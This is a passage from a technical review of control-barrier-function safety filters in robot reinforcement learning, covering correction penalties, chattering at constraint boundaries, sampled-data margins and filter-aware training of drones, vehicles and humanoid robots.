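| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 ± 13.0 | 11.9% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 ± 6.0 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 ± 8.7 | 2.7% |

The best correction weight raised the return by 20% over PPO without a penalty, but by only 1.5% over PPO with a violation penalty, which also produced the smoothest commands. Most of the benefit at deployment on this simpler task was therefore available without a filter in training. Filtering no longer came close to eliminating training violations, but a higher correction weight reduced them. The extra computing time also mattered less here, because the detailed simulator took 14 milliseconds per step and the filter added only about two.

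### Why a low weight leaves the policy helpless

In theory, any positive penalty weight should be enough. Suppose a policy proposes 0.5 m/s and the filter executes 0.2 m/s. If the policy proposed 0.2 m/s instead, the robot would move the same way and receive the same task reward without the penalty. An optimal policy would therefore never trigger the filter, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note, and the penalty would not reduce its reward.

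This argument assumes that the policy can propose exactly the action it needs, but during training the policy samples actions around an average. If the average is exactly at the 0.2 m/s limit, about half the samples fall below it and lose some speed, and the filter slows the other half to 0.2 m/s. Raising the average above the limit reduces the lost speed but increases the penalty.

A calculation for a single step shows the effect of the weight. Suppose the gripper earns a reward equal to its executed speed in m/s, the samples have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, and the penalty is the squared correction. The average proposal that maximizes the expected reward is then:

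| Weight | Best average proposal | Speed with filter | Speed without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
| 1 | 0.26 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| 10 | 0.21 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 100 | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

The speeds in the last two columns assume that the finished policy outputs its average action. With the filter on, the three lower weights produce identical motion, so a test with the filter cannot show how far the policy's own actions exceed the limit. At a weight of 100, the policy stays below the limit to allow for its own sampling noise, so the finished policy is slower than it needs to be.

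The drone's returns follow a similar pattern, but removing the filter did far more harm than flying slightly too fast would explain, probably because the filter also limited the drone's tilt and rotation. A policy with a low weight could command thrusts that would have tipped the drone over and rely on the filter to keep it level. Without the filter, each error would leave the drone in a state the policy had never seen in training, making the next error more likely. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

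### Fine-tuning policies for connected vehicles

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, used a penalty to correct policies that had already learned to drive dangerously. They simulated 16 cars at a roundabout and 12 at an intersection, on maps of real roads. Their CBF filter calculates how close the cars would come to each other and to the lane boundaries if they all braked to a standstill, and allows only actions that keep this braking safe. The cars share their positions, speeds and routes by radio.

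The penalty is proportional to the correction itself, not its square:

3 × (change in next speed / maximum speed + change in next steering angle / maximum steering angle)

If the policy's action would keep a car at the 50 km/h speed limit, but the filter brakes at 6 m/s² for one 0.1 s step, the penalty is 0.13.

Ten policies trained for another 100 rounds on each map with the filter and the penalty. Their collision rate without the filter then fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, with most of the improvement in the first 40 rounds. No car collided during this training. With the filter on, the share of actions it changed fell from 13.7% before fine-tuning to 6.1% after, and it used its emergency braking manoeuvre 0.23 times per thousand vehicle steps, down from 3.1. The number of cars reaching their destinations rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the cars hadn't become safer by stopping.

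Further training without a filter, using a conventional penalty for getting too close, reduced collisions only to 0.59 per kilometre. When Xu and colleagues instead penalized proposals that violated the barrier condition, still without a filter, the finished policies were about as safe as those trained with the filter, but they averaged 0.96 collisions per kilometre during fine-tuning. This suggests that policies can learn the limit from the penalty alone, and that the filter mainly prevents collisions during fine-tuning. The researchers did not test the filter without a penalty, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The fine-tuned policies still need the filter, because one collision every 25 km is far too many for real cars.

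### A guarantee without the filter

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove that penalized interventions can produce a policy that is safe without the filter. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy, such as braking, and an estimate of risk. The risk of an action is the chance that the robot will eventually become unsafe if it takes that action once and then follows the backup policy. SAILR intervenes when

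risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup action > η

where η is a small threshold. If braking now has a 1% risk, and carrying on for one step before braking has a 6% risk, a threshold of 2% triggers an intervention. Comparing the two risks matters when the backup policy can no longer help. If braking is certain to fail, no proposal can be riskier, so SAILR lets the policy try something else.

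When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy takes control. In the data used for learning, the episode ends there with a penalty R. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the policy loses R and all the reward it could still have earned. Let ε be the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best return in this modified task, and P the chance that the best policy for the original task would trigger an intervention. With the interventions switched off, the learned policy then satisfies

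loss of return ≤ (R + 1/(1 − γ)) P + ε

chance of becoming unsafe ≤ chance with interventions on + ε/R

where γ is the discount factor. The two bounds express the trade-off in choosing a penalty. If γ is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. Suppose that ε is 1 and P is 5%. With R = 1, the policy loses at most about 6 units of return, but the safety bound is useless because it adds 100 percentage points of risk. With R = 20, the added risk is at most 5 percentage points and the possible loss of return rises only to 7. In practice, a larger penalty may also make the task harder to learn, which would increase ε.

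The result requires that in every state, at least one action does not trigger an intervention. Otherwise the best policy for the penalized task may still trigger interventions, because the reward it collects beforehand can exceed any finite penalty. A valid CBF meets this requirement by definition, but a CBF filter may not if torque limits leave its optimization problem without a solution. The proof also assumes that an intervention ends the learner's episode, so it does not directly cover filters that correct an action and let the episode continue.

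Wagener and colleagues tested the requirement on a simulated two-legged runner that had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. An intervention rule that predicted the height only one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the trained policies were consistently unsafe without it. The researchers suspect that the rule sometimes left the policy no acceptable action. When the rule looked several steps ahead, the trained policies were safe without it.

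### Timid policies and inherited errors

A penalty can make a policy cautious in the wrong places if the policy can't observe the constraint. For example, an obstacle might lie just to the left of a humanoid's reaching hand in one training scene and just to the right in another. A policy that receives no information about the obstacle must make the same first move in both scenes, so the penalty discourages reaching without teaching the policy which way to go around.

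Mohnot and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning two existing motion-tracking policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, for the simulated G1. The CBF filter provided the constraint information, which described the nearest constraint, including its distance and the direction in which actions were safe. The table gives the share of time in violation and the average position error, with the filter on.

| Fine-tuning with the filter | TWIST2 violations | TWIST2 error | SONIC violations | SONIC error |
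|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| With penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| With constraint information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| With both | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

For TWIST2, penalties alone improved safety modestly but made tracking much less accurate. Constraint information alone improved both safety and accuracy. Penalties became more useful once the policy had this information, although they still reduced accuracy somewhat. For SONIC, the training variants ranked in the same order by violations, but the reductions were much smaller, and the differences in position error were about as large as the variation between training runs.

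A penalized policy also learns the filter's mistakes. If the filter places the wall 3 cm too close, the policy learns to stop 3 cm short, and will probably keep doing so after an engineer corrects the filter. A policy trained without a penalty may still push towards the wall, in which case the correction would take effect immediately. Similarly, a policy that has learned to approach at the rate allowed by a cautious α = 2 will not speed up when an engineer raises α to 5.

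Xu and colleagues show that the choice of barrier greatly affects how often a policy collides. In an earlier stage of their work, they trained policies from scratch without a filter and penalized violations of a barrier condition. One barrier covered only the next step, while the other covered the whole braking manoeuvre. On the map used in training, the trained policies collided 0.71 times per kilometre with the one-step barrier, 0.05 times with the longer one, and 0.86 times with a conventional penalty based on time to collision. On a second map, the one-step barrier did worse than the conventional penalty, at 1.61 collisions per kilometre against 1.27, and the rate with the longer barrier was still 0.59. Policies trained with the longer barrier drove more slowly, at about 39% of the speed limit during training instead of roughly 50%, but nearly as many cars reached their destinations.

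### Choosing the weight

If the filter will always run, a designer may not need a penalty, as the theorem of Oh and colleagues implies for a perfect filter. *FAITH* also leaves safety out of the task reward, so that the policy does not have to balance it against performance. The drone results give some support for a small penalty, since weights from 0.1 to 10 produced similar returns with the filter on. However, a weight of 10 made the commands much smoother than a weight of 0.1, which matters for motors and for the chattering discussed in the next section.

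A higher penalty weight is worth a small loss of return if the filter might fail or engineers plan to remove it. On the simulated drone, raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered the average return with the filter by less than 2% and raised the average return without it from 31 to 211. Raising the weight to 100 lowered the return with the filter by another 4% but made unfiltered flights more consistent. A weight of 1 would have looked best in tests with the filter on, so choosing the weight also requires tests with the filter off that record the worst flights and the number of violations.

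A penalty weight that works on one robot may be wrong for another. If the penalty uses the squared correction, measuring the gripper's speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second makes it 10,000 times larger. The right weight also depends on the scale of the task reward. When Mohnot and colleagues moved from TWIST2 to SONIC, they multiplied their penalty weights by the ratio of the two policies' average returns.

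## Rapid switching of commands at the barrier

Chattering is rapid switching between commands that occurs when a policy keeps commanding motion toward a limit and the filter keeps correcting it. It makes the robot's motion jerky and can carry the robot across the limit. Whether such a policy causes chattering depends on how often the filter runs, how abruptly its correction changes between neighbouring states, and how much noise the sensors add near h = 0.

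### A policy that keeps pushing

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) describe the basic cycle in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. A controller drives the robot toward a limit, and the filter replaces its command with one that may point the other way. Once the robot has backed off, the controller's command is safe again, so the filter lets it through and the robot returns to the limit.

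Filters that discard the proposed action are prone to rapid switching. Suppose a backup switch lets the gripper approach the wall at 0.5 m/s, but makes it retreat at 0.5 m/s whenever the next 0.02-second step would bring it within 1 cm. At 1.5 cm the gripper retreats to 2.5 cm, then advances to 1.5 cm, and keeps reversing at every step. Hysteresis slows the cycle by using separate thresholds for starting and ending an intervention. If the retreat continues until the gripper is at least 5 cm away, the gripper reverses every fourth step, but it swings through 4 cm instead of 1 cm.

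Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) warn in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields that intervene only at the last moment might cause oscillations at the edge of the safe space. Their experiments use grid worlds, so they don't show how large the effect is on a robot.

A CBF filter intervenes earlier and reduces the approach speed gradually. In continuous time, with a flat wall and exact measurements, the gripper slows smoothly even if the policy never stops pushing toward the wall. Chattering with a CBF filter therefore requires another cause in addition to the policy's pushing.

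### The time step and the barrier gain

A digital filter chooses a speed and holds it until the next control step. If the policy pushes harder than the filter allows, the gripper approaches at αh for the whole time step Δt, which gives

h at the next step = (1 − αΔt) × h now

With α = 2 per second and Δt = 0.02 s, the factor is 0.96 and the approach is smooth. The table gives results for higher values of α, often called the barrier gain. The gripper starts 4 mm from the barrier, and the policy proposes 0.5 m/s throughout. Negative distances are beyond the barrier.

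| α (per second) | Factor | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 | 3.84 mm | 3.69 mm | 3.54 mm |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 mm | 1 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 50 | 0 | 0 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| 60 | −0.2 | −0.8 mm | 0.16 mm | −0.03 mm |
| 100 | −1 | −4 mm | 4 mm | −4 mm |
| 110 | −1.2 | −4.8 mm | 5.76 mm | −4.24 mm |

If αΔt is at most 1, the gripper never crosses the barrier. Between 1 and 2, it swings back and forth across the barrier, and the swings shrink. Above 2, the swings grow until the gripper gets far enough away for the filter to pass the full 0.5 m/s. At α = 110, this limits the overshoot to about 5.5 mm, but the commands keep alternating between roughly 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.4 to 0.6 m/s away from it.

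This limits how permissive a CBF filter can be. For a gripper that changes velocity instantly, α = 50 matches the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues, but it leaves no room for timing errors. If one control step lasts 0.024 s instead of 0.02 s, αΔt rises to 1.2 and the gripper overshoots the barrier.

### A bound on the discretization error

The wall is an easy case because h changes in exact proportion to the gripper's movement. For a curved limit, the filter's linear prediction of h is slightly wrong at every step. In *CBF-RL*, Yang and colleagues bound the accumulated error for a point robot that carries out velocities directly. If μ is the largest error that one step can cause, then after k steps

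h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k × h at the start − μ/(αΔt)

In the proof, a single step leaves h no lower than (1 − αΔt) times its old value, minus μ. Each later step shrinks the old errors by the same factor and adds at most one new μ. The errors form a geometric series whose sum cannot exceed μ/(αΔt). As the time step gets shorter, μ shrinks faster than Δt, so the error term goes to zero.

Suppose a gripper must stay within 0.5 m of the arm's base, and the policy moves it sideways along this limit at 0.5 m/s. In one 0.02 s time step, it travels 1 cm in a straight line and ends about 0.1 mm outside the circle. With α = 2, the bound on the total error is 0.1/0.04 = 2.5 mm. The gripper settles about that far outside, where the filter's inward correction balances the outward drift. Halving the time step halves this settling distance. Around a round obstacle, the curvature helps, because a straight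 step along the edge takes the robot away from the obstacle.

The theorem requires 0 < αΔt ≤ 1, so it doesn't cover the overshooting cases in the table. It also assumes that the robot stays in a bounded region and that h is smooth, but the barrier in the point-robot experiments is the smallest of several distances, so it has kinks where the nearest obstacle changes. The bound applies only at the sampled instants, and Yang and colleagues refer to other work for the time between them. They consider steps of up to about 0.01 s typically "small enough", but for longer steps a designer would have to calculate μ to know whether the bound is useful. A bound on h also doesn't ensure smooth commands, since a robot can satisfy it while its commands alternate.

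### Margins for the time between samples

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, show how to guarantee safety at every instant by adding a margin to the barrier condition. One version is

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/Δt) h + ½ Δt η

Here γ is at most 1, and η is an upper bound on how quickly dh/dt can fall while the command stays constant. The ratio γ/Δt takes the place of α, so this condition also requires αΔt ≤ 1. For the gripper moving along its circular limit, η is about 0.5 m/s² and the margin is 0.005 m/s. Over one step, it adds 0.1 mm of inward motion, which cancels the outward drift, so the gripper settles at the limit instead of 2.5 mm outside it. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half as large as a simpler margin based on how fast the terms in the barrier condition can change.

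A cruder margin can cost a lot of space. In *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024) compare h now with its predicted value at the next sample, so they need no derivatives:

h at the next sample − h now ≥ −γh + δ

The guarantee holds between samples if δ is at least the most that h can change in one step. For a gripper with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, that is 1 cm. With γ = 1, the filter stops the gripper 1 cm from the wall. With γ = 0.04, which corresponds to α = 2, it stops the gripper 25 cm away, where the permitted decrease of 0.04h equals δ. The method's advantage is that it handles constraints of higher relative degree without extra barrier functions.

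Another option is to accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a robot stays within a slightly enlarged safe set if the error caused by holding each command is small enough.

### States where the action barely affects the barrier

Even a very short time step may not prevent chattering if the action has almost no immediate effect on h. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a small Crazyflie drone moving vertically. The barrier is an ellipse in height and vertical speed, so thrust changes h only by changing the speed. Slowing the drone raises h, which takes more thrust when it is descending and less when it is rising. When the drone is momentarily at rest, thrust has no immediate effect on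 h, and the filter passes the policy's action unchanged.

In a simulation with a time step of one millisecond, the policy proposed a constant input of −0.1. The filter's output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set. On the real drone, the policy commanded 5% less thrust than the drone needed to hover. The filtered command switched rapidly between 14% below and 37% above hovering thrust, and the drone again left the safe set.

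Brunke and colleagues tested three remedies:

- A term in the filter's objective that favours a safe backup command when the action has little effect on h. On the drone, this kept the chattering between 0.16% below and 2% above hovering thrust, and the drone stayed in the safe set.
- A rotated ellipse, which moves the problem states to places where the policy is safe. It eliminated both the chattering and the violations.
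- Five straight boundaries in place of the ellipse, chosen so that thrust always affects them. This also eliminated the chattering, but it gave up much of the safe set. The drone briefly left the smaller set while staying inside the original one.

The backup term is the most practical remedy for a robot with many joints, because finding all the problem states in advance may take too much computation.

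### Jumps between obstacles

A filter that considers only the nearest obstacle can switch direction when another obstacle becomes nearest. Suppose a point robot drives straight ahead at 0.5 m/s towards a gap between two pillars, one 45° to the left and the other 45° to the right. Both are about 10 cm away, and α = 2. If the left pillar is slightly nearer, the filter adds a rightward velocity of 0.11 m/s. The robot moves about 2 mm sideways in one step, which can make the right pillar the nearest, and the filter then adds 0.11 m/s to the left. While the filter corrects for the left pillar, the robot approaches the right one at 0.35 m/s, although the barrier condition for that pillar allows only 0.2 m/s.

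Enforcing both conditions at once removes the sideways switching here, but requires a solver instead of the single-constraint formula. A smooth approximation of the minimum keeps the formula:

h = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_m))

The gradient of this function is a weighted average of the obstacles' individual gradients, with the most weight on the nearest obstacles. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), it therefore shifts continuously as the nearest obstacle changes. The smooth h never exceeds the true minimum and is at most ln(m)/β below it for m obstacles. With two pillars and β = 50 per metre, the filter treats them as up to 1.4 cm nearer than they are. A larger β reduces this error but makes the gradient change more abruptly.

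The version in *Using Circulation to Mitigate Spurious Equilibria in Control Barrier Function* (2023) averages the exponentials instead of adding them. That makes the result at least as large as the true minimum, so a designer who uses it as a barrier needs an extra safety margin.

Smoothing can also lead to huge corrections midway between two obstacles. The obstacles' gradients cancel there, and the filter divides by the size of the combined gradient, which is nearly zero. *Optimization-free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns of this problem at the boundary of the safe set.

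### Sensor noise

When the filter is active, noise in h passes directly into the executed action. If the measured distance to the wall fluctuates by 1 mm, the permitted speed fluctuates by 2 mm/s at α = 2 and by 60 mm/s at α = 60. Noise matters more when the robot controls acceleration, because the exponential CBF also uses the measured speed.

Malik (2026), in *The Space-Time Transform*, simulates a point that moves along a line and is commanded through its jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. The simulation runs at 200 Hz with position noise of 0.1 m and velocity noise of 0.3 m/s. The barrier condition multiplies the velocity noise by 6.7, producing a random disturbance of about 2 m/s³, while the command is limited to 3.2 m/s³. Malik measures chattering as total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in the command.

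| Filter | Safe runs out of 50 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary higher-order CBF | 64% | 2,186 |
| With a 5 cm safety buffer | 100% | 2,178 |
| With smoothing inside the condition | 100% | 20.9 |

The buffer made the system safe but not smoother. Malik's method smooths the part of the barrier condition that depends on the measured state, but keeps the command's effect immediate. The smoothing adds a delay, so the theoretical guarantee covers a slightly enlarged safe set. Stronger smoothing reduces noise further but also enlarges that set.

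Smoothing the measured distance before it reached the filter failed in every simulated run. The derivative used in the filter's condition no longer contained the command, so the filter could not affect the motion. Smoothing also delays the filter's response to an approaching limit, but the loss of the command was the more basic problem. These runs are a weak test of ordinary state estimators, which estimate position, speed and acceleration and leave the command in the condition.

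### Measuring chattering and planning corrections ahead

The usual measure, proposed in the 2023 study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, is the norm of the rate of change of the inputs. With v_k as the executed action at step k, it is

√( Σ ‖(v_k − v_(k−1))/Δt‖² )

This is the "roughness" in the earlier drone tables. It cannot distinguish switching caused by the filter from jerkiness in the policy itself, so comparisons need a run without the filter. It also ignores direction, so ten successive increases of 0.1 m/s score the same as ten alternating changes of 0.1 m/s. One jump of 1 m/s scores the same as a hundred changes of 0.1 m/s. The score grows with the length of the run, so comparisons need runs of equal length. Counting how often the correction reverses direction would identify chattering more directly.

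The same study uses the measure to test a predictive safety filter that plans its corrections several steps ahead. A standard predictive filter checks a long future trajectory for safety but minimizes only the next correction. It may therefore let the robot come very close to a limit and then correct it sharply. The multi-step version simulates what the controller would propose over the next M steps and minimizes the weighted sum of squared corrections:

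Σ 0.85^j ‖u_j − v_j‖², for j = 0 to M − 1

Here u_j and v_j are the proposed and executed actions j steps ahead. The safety constraints are unchanged, so the new objective keeps the original guarantee.

The researchers tested the filter on a real Crazyflie with a hand-designed controller that commanded it to fly back and forth beyond a position limit. They averaged the results over five flights of 497 steps each.

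| Filter | Input-rate norm | Largest correction | Number of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – |
| One step | 30.26 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on input changes | 15.86 | 0.44 m | 299 |
| Two steps | 23.21 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| Five steps | 13.69 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| Ten steps | 6.18 | 0.30 m | 194 |

With ten steps, the drone's swing near the limit fell from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more often but more gently, much as a CBF filter does when a designer lowers α. Ranking the filters by fewest interventions would therefore have put the roughest one first.

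Penalizing changes in the input also reduced chattering, but in simulation it altered rapid commands that were already safe, which the multi-step filter left unchanged. In simulated cart-pole tests, which included PPO and SAC policies, the multi-step filter reduced the input-rate norm by up to 73%. The one-step filter chattered in these tests even though its model was very accurate, so model mismatch was not necessary for chattering. Computing time rose by 7% for two steps, 22% for five and 60% for ten. The method also needs a controller that the filter can simulate, so it cannot be used with a human operator unless the filter can predict their commands in some other way.

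### What training can change

Filter-aware training with a correction penalty can stop the policy from contributing to the oscillation. Suppose the filter has a badly chosen α of 110, but the policy has learned to approach the wall at a speed of no more than 2h. The filter never needs to correct this approach, so it cannot start the oscillation. A policy that keeps some distance from the limit also reduces the effect of noise in h, because the filter stays inactive.

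Training with the filter but without a penalty discourages pushing against the barrier only if the resulting chattering lowers the task reward. If the gripper reaches its target equally fast with smooth or alternating commands, the return is the same. Oh and colleagues cite reports of chattering in policies that don't account for their filter, but their theorem covers only the return. A designer who wants smooth commands must include smoothness in the reward or build it into the filter.

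The drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues fits this account. On the real drone, filter-aware training with the lowest penalty weight produced commands almost as rough as those from ordinary PPO. In simulation, the combination of filtering, penalty and safe starting states gave only the third-smoothest commands. The researchers trained with a one-step filter but tested with a two-step filter, because this reduced chattering for every kind of policy. Their smoothness results therefore reflect the filter's design as well as the training.

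### Motors and contacts

Rapid switching can damage hardware and make the filter's model less accurate. Malik lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance as hazards for ground vehicles and four-legged robots, but tests only a simulated point. In the 2023 study, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that fast input changes can take a robot outside the conditions under which engineers identified its model, which could lead to constraint violations.

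The hardware measurements in these studies come from small drones, so they are limited evidence about arms and legged robots. An arm cannot reverse its motion fifty times a second, so its gripper would move more smoothly than the wall calculation predicts, but its motors would still receive the alternating commands. In a supporting leg, switching torques would also change the force between the foot and the ground, which might make the foot slip. None of these experiments measured motor wear, heating or foot slip.

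## Legged robots trained with the filter in the loop

A legged robot can stay within every limit its filter enforces and still fall over. In the simulated tests on the Unitree H1, a filter added after training eliminated limit violations on flat ground, yet every filtered run ended in a fall. Training with the filter might help, because the policy could learn to keep its balance while the filter changes its actions. Few experiments on legged robots test this directly, and some described as using a filter in training may have used only a penalty.

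### What legs add to the problem

Falls often begin several steps before the robot goes down, for example with a scuffed foot or a late recovery step that does no immediate harm. A barrier condition limits only how fast h may drop at the current instant, which Ju and colleagues consider too short-sighted for walking. The networks in their shield for the simulated Unitree Go2 instead learn from recorded runs. A state counts as unsafe if the robot fell within a fixed number of time steps afterwards, and states closer to the fall get more weight. As the policy improves, falls become rare and the networks could lose the ability to recognize unsafe states. The researchers therefore store unsafe examples separately and include a fixed share of them in every training batch.

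A walking robot can push only through the feet on the ground. It can't move a supporting foot, so it can't correct a bad foothold until the next step. Each landing also changes the joint velocities abruptly and swaps the roles of the legs, so a barrier on the swinging foot applies to the left leg during one step and the right leg during the next.

Most filters also cover only part of the body. A barrier on the torso's position can keep the torso clear of a pillar but won't stop an arm from hitting it. The barrier doesn't constrain balance either, so if the filter stops the torso abruptly, the robot may need an extra step to stay upright.

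### The CBF-RL training step

Yang and colleagues released CBF-RL in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The method is meant to produce policies that stay safe without a filter at deployment. At each training step, the policy outputs the position it wants to reach next. The program divides the distance to that position by the time step to get a proposed velocity u, and the closed-form CBF filter turns this into a safe velocity v. The simulator then moves the robot to the corrected position. The reward includes a safety term with two parts:

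w [ min(∇h·u + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²) − 1 ]

The first part is the shortfall, written as a negative number, and the second approaches −1 as the correction grows.

For the point robot, the weight w is 100 and σ is 0.5. In the earlier wall example, with the robot 0.10 m from the wall and α = 2 per second, a proposal of 0.5 m/s would lose about 60 points per step, half from each part. Driving towards the goal at full speed earns at most 20 points per step, so pushing against the filter loses more reward than it gains. At 5 m/s the second part has already reached −1 and is flat. The first part still improves by 10 points when the proposal drops by 0.1 m/s, so a policy that has drifted far past the limit is still rewarded for moving back towards it.

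The paper's formula has max where the one above has min, which would reward the robot for satisfying the barrier condition by a margin, and the first part would no longer penalize violations. With α = 1, a robot standing still one metre from the nearest obstacle would earn 100 points per step, five times the reward for heading to the goal at full speed. Yang and colleagues describe the term as a penalty, so they probably meant min. In the obstacle formula for the humanoid, the direction vector also points towards the obstacle instead of away from it. Anyone reproducing the method should check the formulas against the sample code released for the point robot.

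### The point-robot ablation

The CBF-RL ablation, which separates the effects of the filter and the reward, used a point robot rather than a humanoid. The robot had to reach a goal in a walled square without hitting a wall or an obstacle. Start, goal and obstacle positions were random, and every episode began in a safe state. The researchers trained each variant for 1,500 steps and tested it in 1,000 random environments.

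| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The safety reward made no measurable difference with the filter on, but it accounted for nearly all of the improvement with the filter off. Policies trained with the reward alone did almost as well as those trained with both the reward and the filter, and the gap of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The filter mainly helped during training, when both variants that used it learned faster and avoided violations. Xu and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned policies for connected cars.

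When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy with no safety training. In the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, training with a filter did not make the agents worse at flying without one. One possible reason is that the point robot earned up to 20 points per step for heading straight for the goal and, with the filter on, never received the 1-point collision penalty.

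Ordinary training is a weak comparison because its collision penalty of 1 is tiny next to the reward for progress, while the barrier reward has a weight of 100. Yang and colleagues did not test a larger collision penalty, so the ablation can't show how much of the gain came from the barrier formula and how much from giving collisions more weight.

They then repeated the training with random disturbances. At each step, the simulator added a random velocity to the robot's own, with a standard deviation of 20% of its maximum speed. They randomized nothing else in the point-robot task, such as the robot's size or delays. Policies trained with both the filter and the reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter on, and 91.7% without it. Policies trained with the reward alone fell to 87.6%. The four-point gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test environments, and suggests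 that filtering during training can make a policy more robust. It could still reflect luck in training, since they did not report how much success rates varied between training runs.

### From a safe velocity to joint targets

The point robot executes the filter's corrected velocity directly, but the policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid outputs target angles for the 12 lower-body joints. *CBF-RL* does not explain how the filter's correction changes these angles.

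For stairs, the connection is at least easy to construct. The barrier keeps the toe of the swinging foot from hitting a riser, the vertical face of a stair. It is the horizontal distance to the riser of the stair beyond the one the robot is stepping on:

h = x_riser − x_foot

If ω is the list of joint velocities and J_x describes how strongly each joint moves the foot forward, the barrier condition becomes

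−J_x·ω ≥ −αh

This is linear in the joint velocities, so the closed-form filter applies. With α = 5 per second, a foot 10 cm from the riser may move forward at up to 0.5 m/s. However, the formula uses both positions relative to the body and leaves out the body's motion. If the torso moves forward at 0.4 m/s, the gap closes 0.4 m/s faster than the formula gives.

The remaining step is to convert between joint velocities and joint targets. Yang, Li and Ames (2026) write this out in *PAC-MAN* for a G1 that dodges balls. They subtract each joint's current angle from its target and divide by the time step to get a desired velocity. After the filter corrects that velocity, they multiply it by the time step and add the result to the current angle to get a new target.

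The conversion is accurate only if the joint reaches its target angle within one control step, which it often doesn't. A joint motor controlled this way produces torque in proportion to the gap between the target and actual angles, so a knee that supports the robot's weight may need a target 0.1 rad away from its actual angle just to stay still. At 50 Hz, the formula converts this gap to a velocity of 5 rad/s. A filter could then correct a motion that isn't happening and thereby reduce the torque that holds the robot up.

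The obstacle task has a larger gap. Its barrier is the distance between two circles on the ground, one around the robot and one around the obstacle, and the filter would have to correct the torso's horizontal velocity. No joint sets that velocity directly, because it results from how both legs push on the ground. The humanoid section of *CBF-RL* gives only the reward, which compares the robot's velocity with the safe one. A program can calculate this reward without making the robot move at the safe velocity. The general algorithm includes filtering, but it is unclear what, if anything, the filter changed on the humanoid. Mohnot and colleagues offer clearer evidence on this point, since they fine-tuned policies for the simulated G1 with a CBF filter running.

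### CBF-RL on the real humanoid

Yang and colleagues trained the G1 policies in simulation with a time step of 0.005 s, for up to 20,000 training steps. They ran the policies at 50 Hz and transferred them to the real robot without further training or a filter.

In the obstacle test, a depth camera located the obstacles and a program approximated them as cylinders. The operator's velocity command would have driven the robot into them, but the robot changed its own velocity and went around them. It then climbed stairs built from wooden pallets, each 14 cm high and 30 cm deep.

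The stair policy had no camera or terrain map. In training, only the critic received a height map of the ground around the robot. The policy had to infer the stairs from the recent history of the robot's joints and body motion, and it did so well enough to adjust how high the robot lifted its feet. Outdoors, the robot climbed concrete stairs 14 and 15 cm high, with different depths and surface roughness. Indoors, it climbed stairs 30 cm high, while a robot using a policy trained without the CBF changes caught its feet on the risers and stumbled.

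These runs show that a humanoid can climb high stairs after this kind of training, but they give much less evidence about why. The barrier limits only the forward motion of the foot, which also has to rise over the edge of the stair. To help with that, the researchers adjusted the reward for foot height to suit the stair ahead and penalized forces on the swinging foot. Either change could help a robot climb, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the comparison policy had them too. It also gives no success rates for the hardware runs. The researchers did not repeat the four-way ablation on the humanoid, so the figure of 92.7% without a filter applies only to the point robot.

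### When the policy cannot see the hazard clearly

The dodgeball experiments in *PAC-MAN* test how much a humanoid can learn from a barrier when its view of the hazard is poor. A ball flies at a simulated G1 from 2 to 3 m away and arrives about 0.6 s later. The robot succeeds if it stays upright and the ball doesn't touch it. A motionless robot succeeds in 4% of throws, because almost all of them are on target.

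All the policies earn a reward for keeping the ball away from the pelvis. The first barrier method defines h for each body part as its distance to the ball minus a safety radius. It adds a penalty at each moment equal to the largest shortfall from the barrier condition on h for any body part, up to a cap. The second method adds a filter calculation over all 29 joints, with a penalty for the squared correction and another for letting the ball come too close. Yang and colleagues describe this calculation as guidance for the reward, so the simulator may not have executed the corrected motion during training.

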